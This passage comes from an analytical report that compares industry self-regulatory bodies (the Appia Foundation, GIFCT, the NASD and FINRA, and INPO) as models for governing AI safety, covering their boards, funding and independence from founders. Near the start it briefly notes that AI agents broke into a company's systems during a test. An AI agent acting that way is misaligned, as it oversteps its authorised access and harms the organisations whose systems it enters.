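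MLCommons gives a technical reason for much of this. Each test is one question and one answer, so it can only detect hazards in the content of the answer and has to leave out those that need a longer exchange. The group also set out to test products for ordinary use, and Mattson told AIwire that even "AI product safety is a huge space" (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). These are fair reasons for a first version, but they are weaker in 2026, after agents have broken into a company's systems during a test. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* lists a workstream on agents, which suggests that the group accepts this. If it publishes grades for agents, developers will have much more to lose than they did from a test of single answers.

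### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts collaborative software projects, announced the newest shared body, the Appia Foundation. Appia will write open specifications that turn laws and international standards into criteria an assessor can check. Others will do the assessing, so Appia is unlikely to publish an adverse finding itself.

Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* uses a recruitment tool as an example of the problem. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to evaluate candidates, a third connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer configures it. When an auditor asks for proof that the tool complies with the EU's AI Act, each of the four can say the others are responsible. Under Appia's plan, each would prove that the part it controls complies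 and pass the evidence down the chain, so that nobody had to repeat the work.

The 13 initial members have different interests in how this turns out:

- Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply chips, platforms and models. They would like to prove something once instead of answering every customer separately.
- Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens mostly build on other companies' AI, and would benefit if suppliers had to prove more.
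- Nemko and Naaia sell assessment and compliance services, so they gain from demand for checks.
- Armilla AI works in insurance, and needs evidence that predicts which systems will fail.

This mixture is probably a better safeguard than the Forum's board of six developers. If OpenAI proposed a criterion that demanded little of model developers, Siemens might end up with the liability. But although Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, talks about AI decisions on loans, schools and jobs, none of the members represents the applicants, who have the most at stake.

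Appia builds on existing international and European standards, which limits what the developers can decide. Their influence would come from turning general requirements into specific ones. A law may require adequate testing, and whoever writes the specification decides whether that means one test or twenty. Appia has had a workstream on the AI Act from the start, so companies subject to the law are helping to define what counts as evidence of compliance. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found Appia. Ann O'Leary, a vice president of global affairs at OpenAI, says Appia can help "translate emerging frontier AI practices into open specifications", which could make OpenAI's existing practices mandatory for everyone.

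Smaller companies have similar hopes. OPAQUE, which sells technology for running AI confidentially, joined in July and wants to contribute its work on cryptographic evidence (OPAQUE, 2026). A specification that required such evidence might improve safety and would presumably also benefit OPAQUE.

### What a host can and cannot protect

Appia's founders placed it under an existing organisation, the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that provides staff and a legal structure for groups writing technical standards. According to Clubic, this guarantees shared intellectual property, open governance and no single owner. The specifications will be public, so a founder that leaves should not be able to take them away. These terms help protect the project from being taken over by one company.

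Appia's launch announcement gives no fees, board seats or voting rules, so it is unclear who pays, who sets priorities, or whether Appia sells seats at all. It could follow another Linux Foundation project, the Agentic AI Foundation, where founding platinum membership cost $350,000, according to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025). At that price, the project's eight founding platinum members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would have contributed $2.8 million, nearly as much as the Forum's revenue for 2025.

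Paying members have more influence over some committees than others. The LF AI & Data Foundation's *LF AI Data Foundation Election Process and Guidelines* (2025), which apply to another sister project, let representatives of established software projects vote for the technical committee alongside the premier members, so a good engineer can gain a say through the work. Representatives of premier and general members and the chair of the technical committee elect the governing board, which usually controls the budget in Linux Foundation projects. If Appia follows this pattern, its working groups could write a strict specification in an open process, but only on a subject that the paying members had agreed to fund.

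Appia also plans an advisory council with members from academia, governments and civil society, like the one the Forum promised and apparently never formed.

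## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has had an advisory body of the kind Appia plans for several years. Technology companies started GIFCT as a joint project and later made it a separate organisation with its own director and staff. It is therefore the closest earlier case for testing whether legal separation makes a jointly run body more independent of its founders.

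Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched GIFCT in 2017 to keep terrorists and violent extremists from using their services, according to BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2021). Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024) reports that they acted under pressure from American and European governments. At first, an executive committee of senior people from the four companies ran everything, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. Amazon, Dropbox, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined in 2019, although Microsoft already owned LinkedIn and Facebook already owned WhatsApp.

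In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Copies of the video spread quickly to other services. Later that year GIFCT announced that it would become independent of its parent companies, and in 2020 it hired Nicholas Rasmussen as its first executive director, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Introduction HR Toolkit*.

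### The shared database

GIFCT's best-known tool is a database of hashes, which are short codes that software computes from pictures or videos. A member that finds terrorist material on its service can add the material's hash to the database, and other members can then recognise copies without being sent the material. Each company applies its own rules to matches, so a match does not automatically lead to deletion. GIFCT states in *The Definitions and Legislation Project* that it does not advise members on which groups or people to designate as terrorist.

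The database at first covered material connected with groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list, a standard the companies had not written themselves. The Christchurch attacker belonged to no listed group, and after the attack GIFCT widened the criteria to include material that attackers make about their own attacks. The change was sensible, but it gave GIFCT and its members more to decide. The UN determines which groups are on its list, whereas someone at GIFCT or a member company has to judge whether a particular shooting and video qualify.

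GIFCT announces some of these decisions in its *News & Updates*. It reported activating its response to attackers' content after violence in Trescore Balneario in Italy, San Diego, Montreal, and Schongau in Germany, all between March and July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum has published nothing as specific about its members' exchanges.

The contents of the database are much harder to check. Nobody can tell from a hash what the original video showed, so a journalist whose footage keeps disappearing cannot find the mistake by reading the database. One company's error can also affect what people can post on several other services. Even correct removals can do harm if they destroy evidence of a crime. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) has a chapter on the removal and preservation of content.

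Outsiders depend largely on what GIFCT chooses to disclose. It has published a transparency report for seven years running, and in June 2021 one of its working groups recommended ways to make it more transparent (GIFCT, 2021). Microsoft and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, led that group, so a founder helped decide what to recommend about the openness of an organisation it governed.

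### The board after separation

When GIFCT became a separate non-profit, an operating board replaced the executive committee, but Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube still held the seats. According to an explainer that GIFCT (2022) later revised, the executive director and staff lead the daily work and the founders' board governs. The staff now worked for GIFCT itself, but board members employed by the four founding companies could overrule them.

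The founders' majority has since shrunk, as the table shows. The last row assumes that the three remaining founders stay and that GIFCT fills every elected seat.

| Period | Founders on the governing body | Elected members |
|---|---|---|
| Before separation | Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube | None |
| After separation | The same four | None |
| 2026 | Meta, Microsoft, YouTube | Discord, Twitch |
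| After the planned expansion | Meta, Microsoft, YouTube | Three |

According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the founders do not have to stand for election, while the other members choose their representatives every year. If each director has one vote and a majority decides, the three founders can still outvote Discord and Twitch. With a third elected member on the board, the founders would lose their majority and need at least one vote from outside their group.

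The elections may limit the founders' influence less than they appear to. Only two companies stood in November 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025), and there were at most two seats to fill. Some founders also own other members: Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, and Meta owns WhatsApp. If these subsidiaries vote separately, these two founders have extra influence over who joins them on the board.

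All of GIFCT's directors come from companies, and the chair rotates among them. The 2025 chair was YouTube's vice president for government affairs and public policy. The 2026 chair is David Tessler, who directs Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. He specialises in GIFCT's subject, but he also has to defend Meta's decisions on it.

Member companies fund GIFCT's operations. The founders have contributed from the start, and other members began to do so in 2021, in amounts set by their tier, according to GIFCT (2022). Having more contributors makes it easier for GIFCT to survive the loss of one. But all of them are companies whose services GIFCT might want to criticise, so the change protects its staff better against pressure from a single member than against pressure from the whole industry.

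### Advice without a vote

Governments and civil society take part through the Independent Advisory Committee. It meets alongside the operating board and writes an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and past performance. Its members in 2026 include the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, representatives of the European Union and the UN, and ten people from civil society.

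The rules protect the advisory committee from governments more than from companies. Civil society must have a majority, the chair can't represent a government, and every participating government must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have promised to protect human rights online. But the companies on the operating board periodically review and change the committee's composition, so they can influence both who advises them and whether the board follows the advice.

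GIFCT (2025) announced in October 2025 that Jonathan Russell would chair the committee. He was working for Violence Prevention Network, a civil society organisation, and had previously worked on preventing terrorism at Meta, one of GIFCT's founding companies. This experience probably helps him give practical advice, but it also makes him somewhat less of an outsider than someone who had never worked for a founder.

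There is a good argument for denying governments a vote. If police and security ministries helped govern a database that companies use to block content, they could suppress material without passing a law or going to court. That argument does not apply to civil society, which also has no vote. The Partnership on AI gives half its board seats to non-profits, and GIFCT could have offered seats to human rights groups while keeping governments in an advisory role.

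In November 2026 GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council, describing the aim as a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model" (GIFCT, 2026). A smaller group with relevant expertise might give better advice than a large committee that meets occasionally. But flexibility could also let GIFCT consult critics only when it wants to. Much depends on whether the council can choose its own subjects and publish its advice.

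### The human rights assessment

In his first six months on the job, Rasmussen met online with people from industry, government, academia and civil society. He recalled in a letter to stakeholders, *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021), that human rights were a concern in the civil society meetings. In late 2020 GIFCT commissioned BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on their social responsibilities, to examine the forum's strategy, governance and activities.

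GIFCT paid for BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, but BSR retained editorial control, according to the assessment. BSR's researchers worked from December 2020 to May 2021 and covered terrorist content, governance, accountability and transparency. The full assessment came out that July, within about a year of GIFCT hiring its first director. None of the AI bodies covered so far is known to have commissioned and published an equally broad outside review of itself.

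GIFCT adopted some of the advice quickly. In its reply to BSR, it said it had revised its membership criteria during the assessment to make the process clearer and to connect counterterrorism work with respect for human rights. It later adopted a human rights policy, which it updated in May 2026, and introduced human rights training materials in 2025. These measures placed some demands on applicants and staff but did not reduce the founders' power.

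GIFCT took much longer to act on the advice about its board. One of BSR's key recommendations was to expand the board beyond the four founders, and the advisory committee had called for the same change. The board changed its rules in 2024. In December 2025, almost four and a half years after BSR published its assessment, GIFCT (2025) announced that members had elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026.

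The delay does not prove that the founders resisted, because GIFCT was still growing and an election means little when there are few members to vote. Still, outsiders asked for a change in who holds power, and the founders, whose agreement was required, eventually accepted it. The expansion brought in more companies but no directors from outside the industry.

### The trouble with X

Twitter received a seat on GIFCT's board as one of its founders. Elon Musk later bought the company and renamed it X. He let banned extremists return, let anyone buy a verification mark and dismissed much of the moderation team, according to a Sunday Times story summarised in New India Abroad's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*.

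By August 2024 the dispute had reached the newspapers. Khaleej Times, drawing on the same story, reported that members of GIFCT believed X's membership and seat on the board undermined the group's credibility. Israel Hayom attributed this criticism to GIFCT itself, probably by mistake, since neither GIFCT nor X had immediately responded to requests for comment. The difference matters because a public statement by GIFCT would have been a finding against a founder, while members' complaints to a journalist were not.

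X is no longer on the board. GIFCT's 2026 governance page lists the founding companies as Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, omitting X. GIFCT does not explain the change there or in its announcement about Discord and Twitch, so it is unclear whether X resigned, the other founders forced it out, or it remains an ordinary member.

The episode shows a weakness of permanent seats. Founders usually get them because they care about the problem and have the expertise to address it, but a company keeps its seat when its owner changes. An elected member that dismissed its moderators could lose the next election, whereas GIFCT's members had no such regular opportunity to remove X.

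### What legal separation changed

Becoming a separate organization gave GIFCT a director who could speak for it to governments and critics, and staff whose promotions did not depend on a founder. It also let GIFCT admit more companies and collect money from them. Membership rose to 39 by November 2025 and 44 a year later, and the seven platforms that joined in 2025 included Anthropic, Roblox, Snap and TikTok, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). This growth would have been harder to manage if four companies had been running the project from their own offices.

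The conversion did not by itself change who could give the staff orders. The founders held every board seat for about five years afterward, and the later changes came from new election rules and X's departure. In 2025 GIFCT called itself "increasingly independent" while also praising its "member-centric approach". The second description fits its services well. GIFCT gives members private research, advice and an internal portal, and asks them what it should work on next, much as a trade association would.

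GIFCT needs to consult its members closely because only they can remove terrorist material from their services. But this does not justify giving them the only votes on what GIFCT publishes about them, just as AI developers' expertise does not justify giving them the same power over what a safety body publishes about them.

### The four tests

GIFCT partly passes the test of taking up new subjects. The founders probably did not originally plan an outside review of its governance, and Rasmussen's meetings with civil society seem to have helped bring the review about. But the founders' board must at least have tolerated it. The wider criteria for the database are weaker evidence that GIFCT sets its own agenda, since the Christchurch attack put every founder under pressure to do something similar.

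GIFCT is not known to have made an adverse finding against a member. BSR's assessment examined GIFCT, not any one company's moderation practices. The case of X is especially revealing because the members' complaints were serious and concerned GIFCT's central purpose, yet the public learned of them from a newspaper. GIFCT also holds its annual member forum in private, and the 2025 meeting was under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what.

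Some applicants may have changed their policies to meet the membership criteria, but GIFCT has not named a member that made a costly change to its service for that reason. The best example of changed conduct is the founders' decision to share GIFCT's board with elected members, which reduced the founders' power. GIFCT links that decision directly to BSR's recommendation and the advisory committee's advice. But the decision affected how the founders run GIFCT and did not require them to alter their own products.

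GIFCT has kept operating since X, one of its founders, left its board. None of the AI bodies has yet had to do the same. GIFCT has since gained members, and it reports a record number of emergency responses in 2026. This is good evidence that it can function without one of its four founding companies, but weaker evidence that its staff can defy the founders, because Meta, Microsoft and YouTube may also have welcomed X's departure.

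## How the American brokers' self-regulator was made more independent

American brokers have had a self-regulator since 1939, far longer than AI developers or social media companies have had joint bodies. Today it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms and punishes violations. The brokers pay for it, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, as Ramzanali and Lenhart noted in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

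Public members now outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Until 1996, the by-laws of its forerunner, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), guaranteed member firms a majority. The firms lost that majority after a scandal over how dealers set share prices.

### Public duties under private control

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, recounts that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" and hoped it would never have to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 applied the same idea to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares with one another and with customers instead of on an exchange. The NASD began work under that law in 1939.

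From then on the NASD had legal duties that no AI body has. Its rules had to prevent fraud and protect investors, and they could not fix minimum profits or discriminate unfairly among customers or brokers. Yet the members controlled how it carried out these duties. According to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD, local committees of members decided which disciplinary cases to bring, judged those cases and chose which firms to admit. NASD staff who wanted to discipline a firm therefore needed permission from people in the same business.

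A 1963 study by SEC staff found that some over-the-counter dealers refused to trade at the prices they had quoted, shared information about customers and blackballed competitors. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over self-regulators. Until then, the SEC could generally do little about a self-regulator that neglected its duties except write new rules or end its registration, which would have left nobody to do its work.

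In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic market that grew into the second largest stock market in the United States. The NASD owned Nasdaq and policed the dealers who traded on it. Nasdaq competed with the New York Stock Exchange for company listings, so the NASD had a commercial reason not to publicise its dealers' misconduct.

### The missing prices

A dealer makes money by buying shares at one price and selling them at a slightly higher one. The difference is the dealer's spread. Customers usually traded at the best prices any dealer was quoting, so their costs depended on the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, which traders call the inside spread. The SEC illustrates this with three dealers in one stock:

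| Dealer | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $20¾ |
| B | $20¼ | $21 |
| C | $20½ | $21¼ |

Each dealer has a spread of 75 cents, but a customer can buy from A at $20¾ and sell to C at $20½, so the inside spread is 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. If a fourth dealer offered to buy at $20⅝, the loss would halve to $125.

At the time, dealers quoted most Nasdaq shares in eighths of a dollar. If they had set prices independently, odd eighths such as ⅛ and ⅝ should have appeared alongside even ones such as ¼ and ½. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined quotes for 100 actively traded stocks and found almost no odd eighths in 70 of them, including Apple. When dealers avoid odd eighths, the inside spread can't fall below 25 cents.

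Christie and Schultz then tested more innocent explanations. Traders might use round prices because these make bargaining quicker, or the stocks might differ in trading activity or other characteristics that affect a dealer's costs. None of these explained the missing quotes. They could not rule out implicit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without a formal agreement, though the result didn't prove that dealers had agreed to avoid odd eighths.

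Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. They also found that almost all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together.

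The cost of dealing in these shares is unlikely to have halved overnight, so the dealers had evidently been able to quote odd eighths all along. The newspapers may not have been the only reason spreads narrowed. On 24 May a senior NASD executive had met dealers at the offices of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and urged them to narrow their spreads.

Some economists still defended the dealers and attributed the missing quotes to brokers directing orders to preferred dealers. Price data alone might not have settled the argument, but the SEC could compel dealers to hand over evidence. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls and questioned traders under oath.

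They learned that, by convention, a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more was expected to quote prices only in even eighths. More than 3,200 stocks, over 80 percent of the domestic stocks that the SEC examined, fit this pattern. Dealers who broke the convention sometimes received harassing phone calls, and other dealers refused to trade with them. A narrower quote from one dealer reduced all dealers' profits, because the others usually had to match it when they filled their own customers' orders.

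The SEC also compared Nasdaq with Instinet, a private trading system for professionals, whose quotes did not affect the prices dealers owed the public. On Instinet, dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally, and about 85 percent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. This comparison is probably the best answer to the innocent explanations, since the stocks and the dealers were the same in both places.

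The Justice Department investigated the dealers under antitrust law and sued Alex. Brown & Sons and others. The settlement notice on GovInfo defines the "quoting convention" much as the SEC did. The department found no evidence that all the dealers had made an express agreement "in a smoke-filled room". The SEC agreed, but pointed out that the convention could harm investors even without such an agreement.

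### What the NASD already knew

The NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990 members of its Trading Committee discussed it as an "ethic" of the market, and two of them said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls asking why. NASD staff were present, including some from the legal and market surveillance departments. The committee decided that a trade association of securities traders should handle the matter, and the NASD did not investigate.

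In 1992 a senior NASD executive studied the problem and wrote a memorandum for its top management. He noted the missing odd eighths two years before Christie and Schultz published their study, described the pressure on dealers who did not follow the others, and recommended protecting them. The NASD again opened no investigation. When Forbes magazine reported the intimidating calls in 1993, the same executive told his colleagues that he believed the report.

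The NASD responded more energetically to the academic study. It publicly denied the findings, asked dealers and listed companies for support, and paid for research to discredit the study. In one agreement with an outside economist, it kept the right to stop publication by paying $1,000. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, by contrast, let the consultants who assessed it keep editorial control.

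The NASD had expertise and access, and its staff had found the problem and proposed a remedy. But they worked for an organisation whose most powerful members profited from leaving things as they were. That conflict of interest matters for judging any jointly run body.

The NASD did discipline members, and vigorously in one area. Dealers had complained repeatedly about how small brokers were using its Small Order Execution System, which automatically carried out small customers' orders. The NASD then set up a telephone line for reporting violations and inspected some of the heaviest users. A New York committee drawn largely from dealer firms closely examined new applicants likely to use the system heavily, and sometimes delayed their applications substantially.

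Some of these brokers may well have broken the rules, as the SEC acknowledged. But their competitors had asked for the crackdown, so it is weak evidence of the NASD's independence. When the brokers filed several thousand complaints in 1994 that dealers would not trade at their quoted prices, an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints, using criteria inconsistent with the NASD's own rule.

The SEC's count of formal disciplinary cases gives a better idea of how willing the NASD was to discipline powerful members. The table covers firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, including the larger ones.

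| Year | Refusing to trade at a quoted price | Poor reporting of trades | Quoting too wide a spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 | 44 |

Cases in the first two columns were rare until 1995, the year after the SEC opened its formal inquiry, even though there were enough violations to bring more cases. In 1994 Nasdaq dealers reported at least 3.6 percent of trades late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange.

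The NASD looks better in the third column, but the rule it had enforced was badly designed. The rule limited each dealer's spread to 125 percent of the average of the three narrowest spreads. If a few dealers narrowed their spreads, the others might have to follow, so the rule gave dealers another reason to discourage competition.

### The changes of 1995 and 1996

The NASD's board appointed a committee in November 1994 to review the NASD's structure, and chose Warren Rudman, a former US senator, to lead it. By then investors had sued the dealers, the Los Angeles Times had run a series on Nasdaq and the SEC had opened its inquiry. The board told the committee not to examine what the SEC was investigating, so the committee had to recommend a new structure without being able to establish what had gone wrong in the old one.

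In September 1995, the Rudman committee nevertheless described the influential Trading Committee as "a dealers' committee" and advised the NASD to put regulation and the stock market in separate subsidiaries. It also recommended that public representatives hold at least half the seats on the boards of the NASD and each subsidiary. The NASD largely adopted these recommendations in early 1996.

In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and the securities laws. It formally censured the NASD, which accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings. Between them, the NASD's reorganisation and the settlement brought several changes:

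- People from outside the industry received a majority on the NASD's main board and half the seats on the boards of its two subsidiaries.
- One subsidiary, NASD Regulation, took charge of enforcement, and the other ran Nasdaq.
- Staff no longer needed a members' committee to approve a disciplinary case. Professional hearing officers would preside over hearings, although industry representatives still made up most of each panel.
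- The NASD promised its staff independence from members' commercial interests, and its internal auditors a direct line to the board.
- It authorised $25 million for surveillance and enforcement and committed another $75 million over five years. It could ask the SEC to change the commitment if the full sum proved unfeasible.

The NASD had known about the convention since 1990, but it did not appoint the Rudman committee until outsiders had published their evidence and a federal agency with power to punish it was investigating. Member firms lost their guaranteed majority 57 years after the NASD's founding. Although the NASD had begun reorganising before its censure, these dates make it hard to call the change self-reform.

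The SEC's powers were necessary but had not been enough. The SEC had supervised the NASD throughout, and had held its wider powers for almost 20 years when Christie and Schultz's study appeared. In its report, the SEC accepted some responsibility for what had happened. The study was only part of what prompted the inquiry, since brokers were already complaining that dealers used the NASD's rules to hinder competition.

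The new board's effect is harder to judge. The rise in disciplinary cases came in 1995, before outsiders had a majority, so the inquiry probably caused it. The SEC also changed the market directly through new order handling rules, which required dealers to show customers' better-priced orders to the public. In January 1997 it approved NASD rules putting these into effect (SEC 1997). Any later fall in spreads might therefore be due more to these rules than to the board.

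Public directors and a larger enforcement budget do not seem to have fully changed how the dealers treated one another. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) thought that dealers were still engaging in anticompetitive practices at the time of their study. They predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often when quoting anonymously, because they could then avoid retaliation, and the results were consistent with this.

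### FINRA today

Nasdaq later left the NASD to become a separate exchange, as the SEC's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* (2006) describes. This completed their separation, going further than Rudman had recommended. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

FINRA still relies on the industry for funding, but its rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. It can fine and expel its members. Federal law requires brokers to belong to FINRA to stay in business, according to the law firm WSHB.

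Compulsory membership makes FINRA less vulnerable than voluntary AI bodies to members' threats to leave. In the earlier example of five companies, the least willing one could weaken a rule by making that threat. A broker has little use for it, because brokers can't take their fees elsewhere and leaving FINRA would generally mean giving up their business. Brokers can still lobby, and large ones presumably have more influence than small ones.

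The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules and can change them. This makes it harder for members to weaken a rule in private, but the review takes time. The NASD filed the rule changes for Nasdaq's departure in July 2005, and the SEC approved them almost a year later, though it partly approved the order handling rules in under two months. This difference in speed would matter to AI developers, who may release several models in a year.

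Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. An AI safety body that copied only FINRA's board structure would therefore lack much of what makes FINRA work. AI developers have so far proposed to start with voluntary participation.

### Too close to the industry

Public directors do not guarantee that a board will serve the public. The Council on Foreign Relations reports concerns about "composition drift", in which the public representatives' conflicts of interest change and draw the board away from public priorities. Someone who has spent a career among brokers, or hopes to work for one, can still count as public under the rules.

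FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has also called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*. *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reports that in September 2026 state regulators urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of social media and AI more closely, while FINRA was considering giving brokers more freedom in dealing with customers. Neither example proves that brokers control FINRA, because a regulator may reasonably decide that a rule is too strict, and people in the industry will often be the first to know.

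In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, accepts that self-regulators could help govern AI, but only in a narrow role alongside public oversight. He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The NASD's record supports him. Its members kept spreads wide for years even though the law forbade the NASD to fix minimum profits and a federal agency supervised it. A body without either constraint would have had even less reason to act. Yet after documenting this, the SEC chose to reform the NASD rather than close it. The SEC still valued the industry's detailed knowledge and the resources that self-regulation adds to the government's. If the government had lacked the staff to police thousands of stocks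 itself, closing the NASD might have left investors worse off.

### Too powerful for a private body

Other critics object to FINRA's power over firms that have no real choice about joining. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, has brought the best-known challenge. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, FINRA accused Alpine of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, and tried to expel it. Alpine sued in October 2022, arguing that the Constitution does not allow a private body to exercise such power.

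One of Alpine's arguments relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private organisations. Alpine also argued that FINRA is really part of the government, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint its officers with the Senate's consent. This is in tension with the first argument, which treats FINRA as too private to hold its powers.

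Alpine won a limited victory in a federal appeals court in Washington in November 2024. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that the court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine in a fast-track proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, based on what Alpine was likely to prove. The judges agreed about expulsion but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Carlton Fields reports that the dissenting judge, Justin Walker, objected that FINRA uses its enforcement powers "unilaterally" until the SEC accepts an appeal.

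The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but did not settle the constitutional questions (see Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). The Trump administration had opposed Alpine's petition without defending FINRA's structure. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it argued only that the case was at too early a stage to be a good one for deciding the matter.

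In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the complaint against FINRA by Alpine and another firm, Scottsdale Capital Advisors. She decided seven of the eight counts in FINRA's favour and held that it is a private entity, AltsWire reported. The eighth claimed that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial. Howell ruled that the two firms would have to take this claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

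After the litigation, anyone copying FINRA has to decide how closely the government should supervise the private regulator. Close supervision makes the regulator easier to defend in court, but the Cato Institute argues that it also brings the appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. For AI, Cato proposes that private bodies test models while government agencies keep the power to block them. Under the 2024 ruling, a private body that could shut a company out of its market before any public official had reviewed the decision would probably lose in court.

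## Self-policing in nuclear power and in chemicals

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's safety body, earned a reputation for strictness without the majority of outsiders that the American brokers' board gained in 1996. Its board is made up of senior industry executives, most of them chief executives. Executives also ran Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, but researchers have found no sign that it made its members' plants cleaner. Both were set up after disasters, so comparing them may show what makes companies strict with one another when no outsider has a vote.

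### The nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. The first leaders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that by April and May many people in the industry saw the need to help one another focus on safety. A presidential inquiry then urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded INPO that December. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over 100 interviews, describes safety practices before the accident as appalling.

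The utilities each had an unusually strong reason to care how well the others ran their plants. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Plant owners also insure one another against damage on their sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A badly run plant could therefore hurt a careful utility's finances as well as its reputation.

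Self-interest was not quite enough to get everyone to join INPO. James Ellis, its president in 2010, credits one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

### Inspections and grades

According to the oil spill commission, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how managers responded to problems.

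INPO had about 400 employees and a 2010 budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors. Each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned. INPO matched the industry's salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent (about seven to ten sites) a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the owners of the top plants and did not mention the others.

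The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. The mutual insurer could look at the grades, although it did not receive copies, and it charged less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer how it would arrange equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its cover, so it had little power to weaken a rule by threatening to leave. No utility had left by the time of the commission's report.

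INPO did not publish the grades, but it met the NRC four times a year and told the agency about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC could order a plant to shut down. A chief executive who ignored INPO therefore risked action by the insurer and the government.

### Peach Bottom

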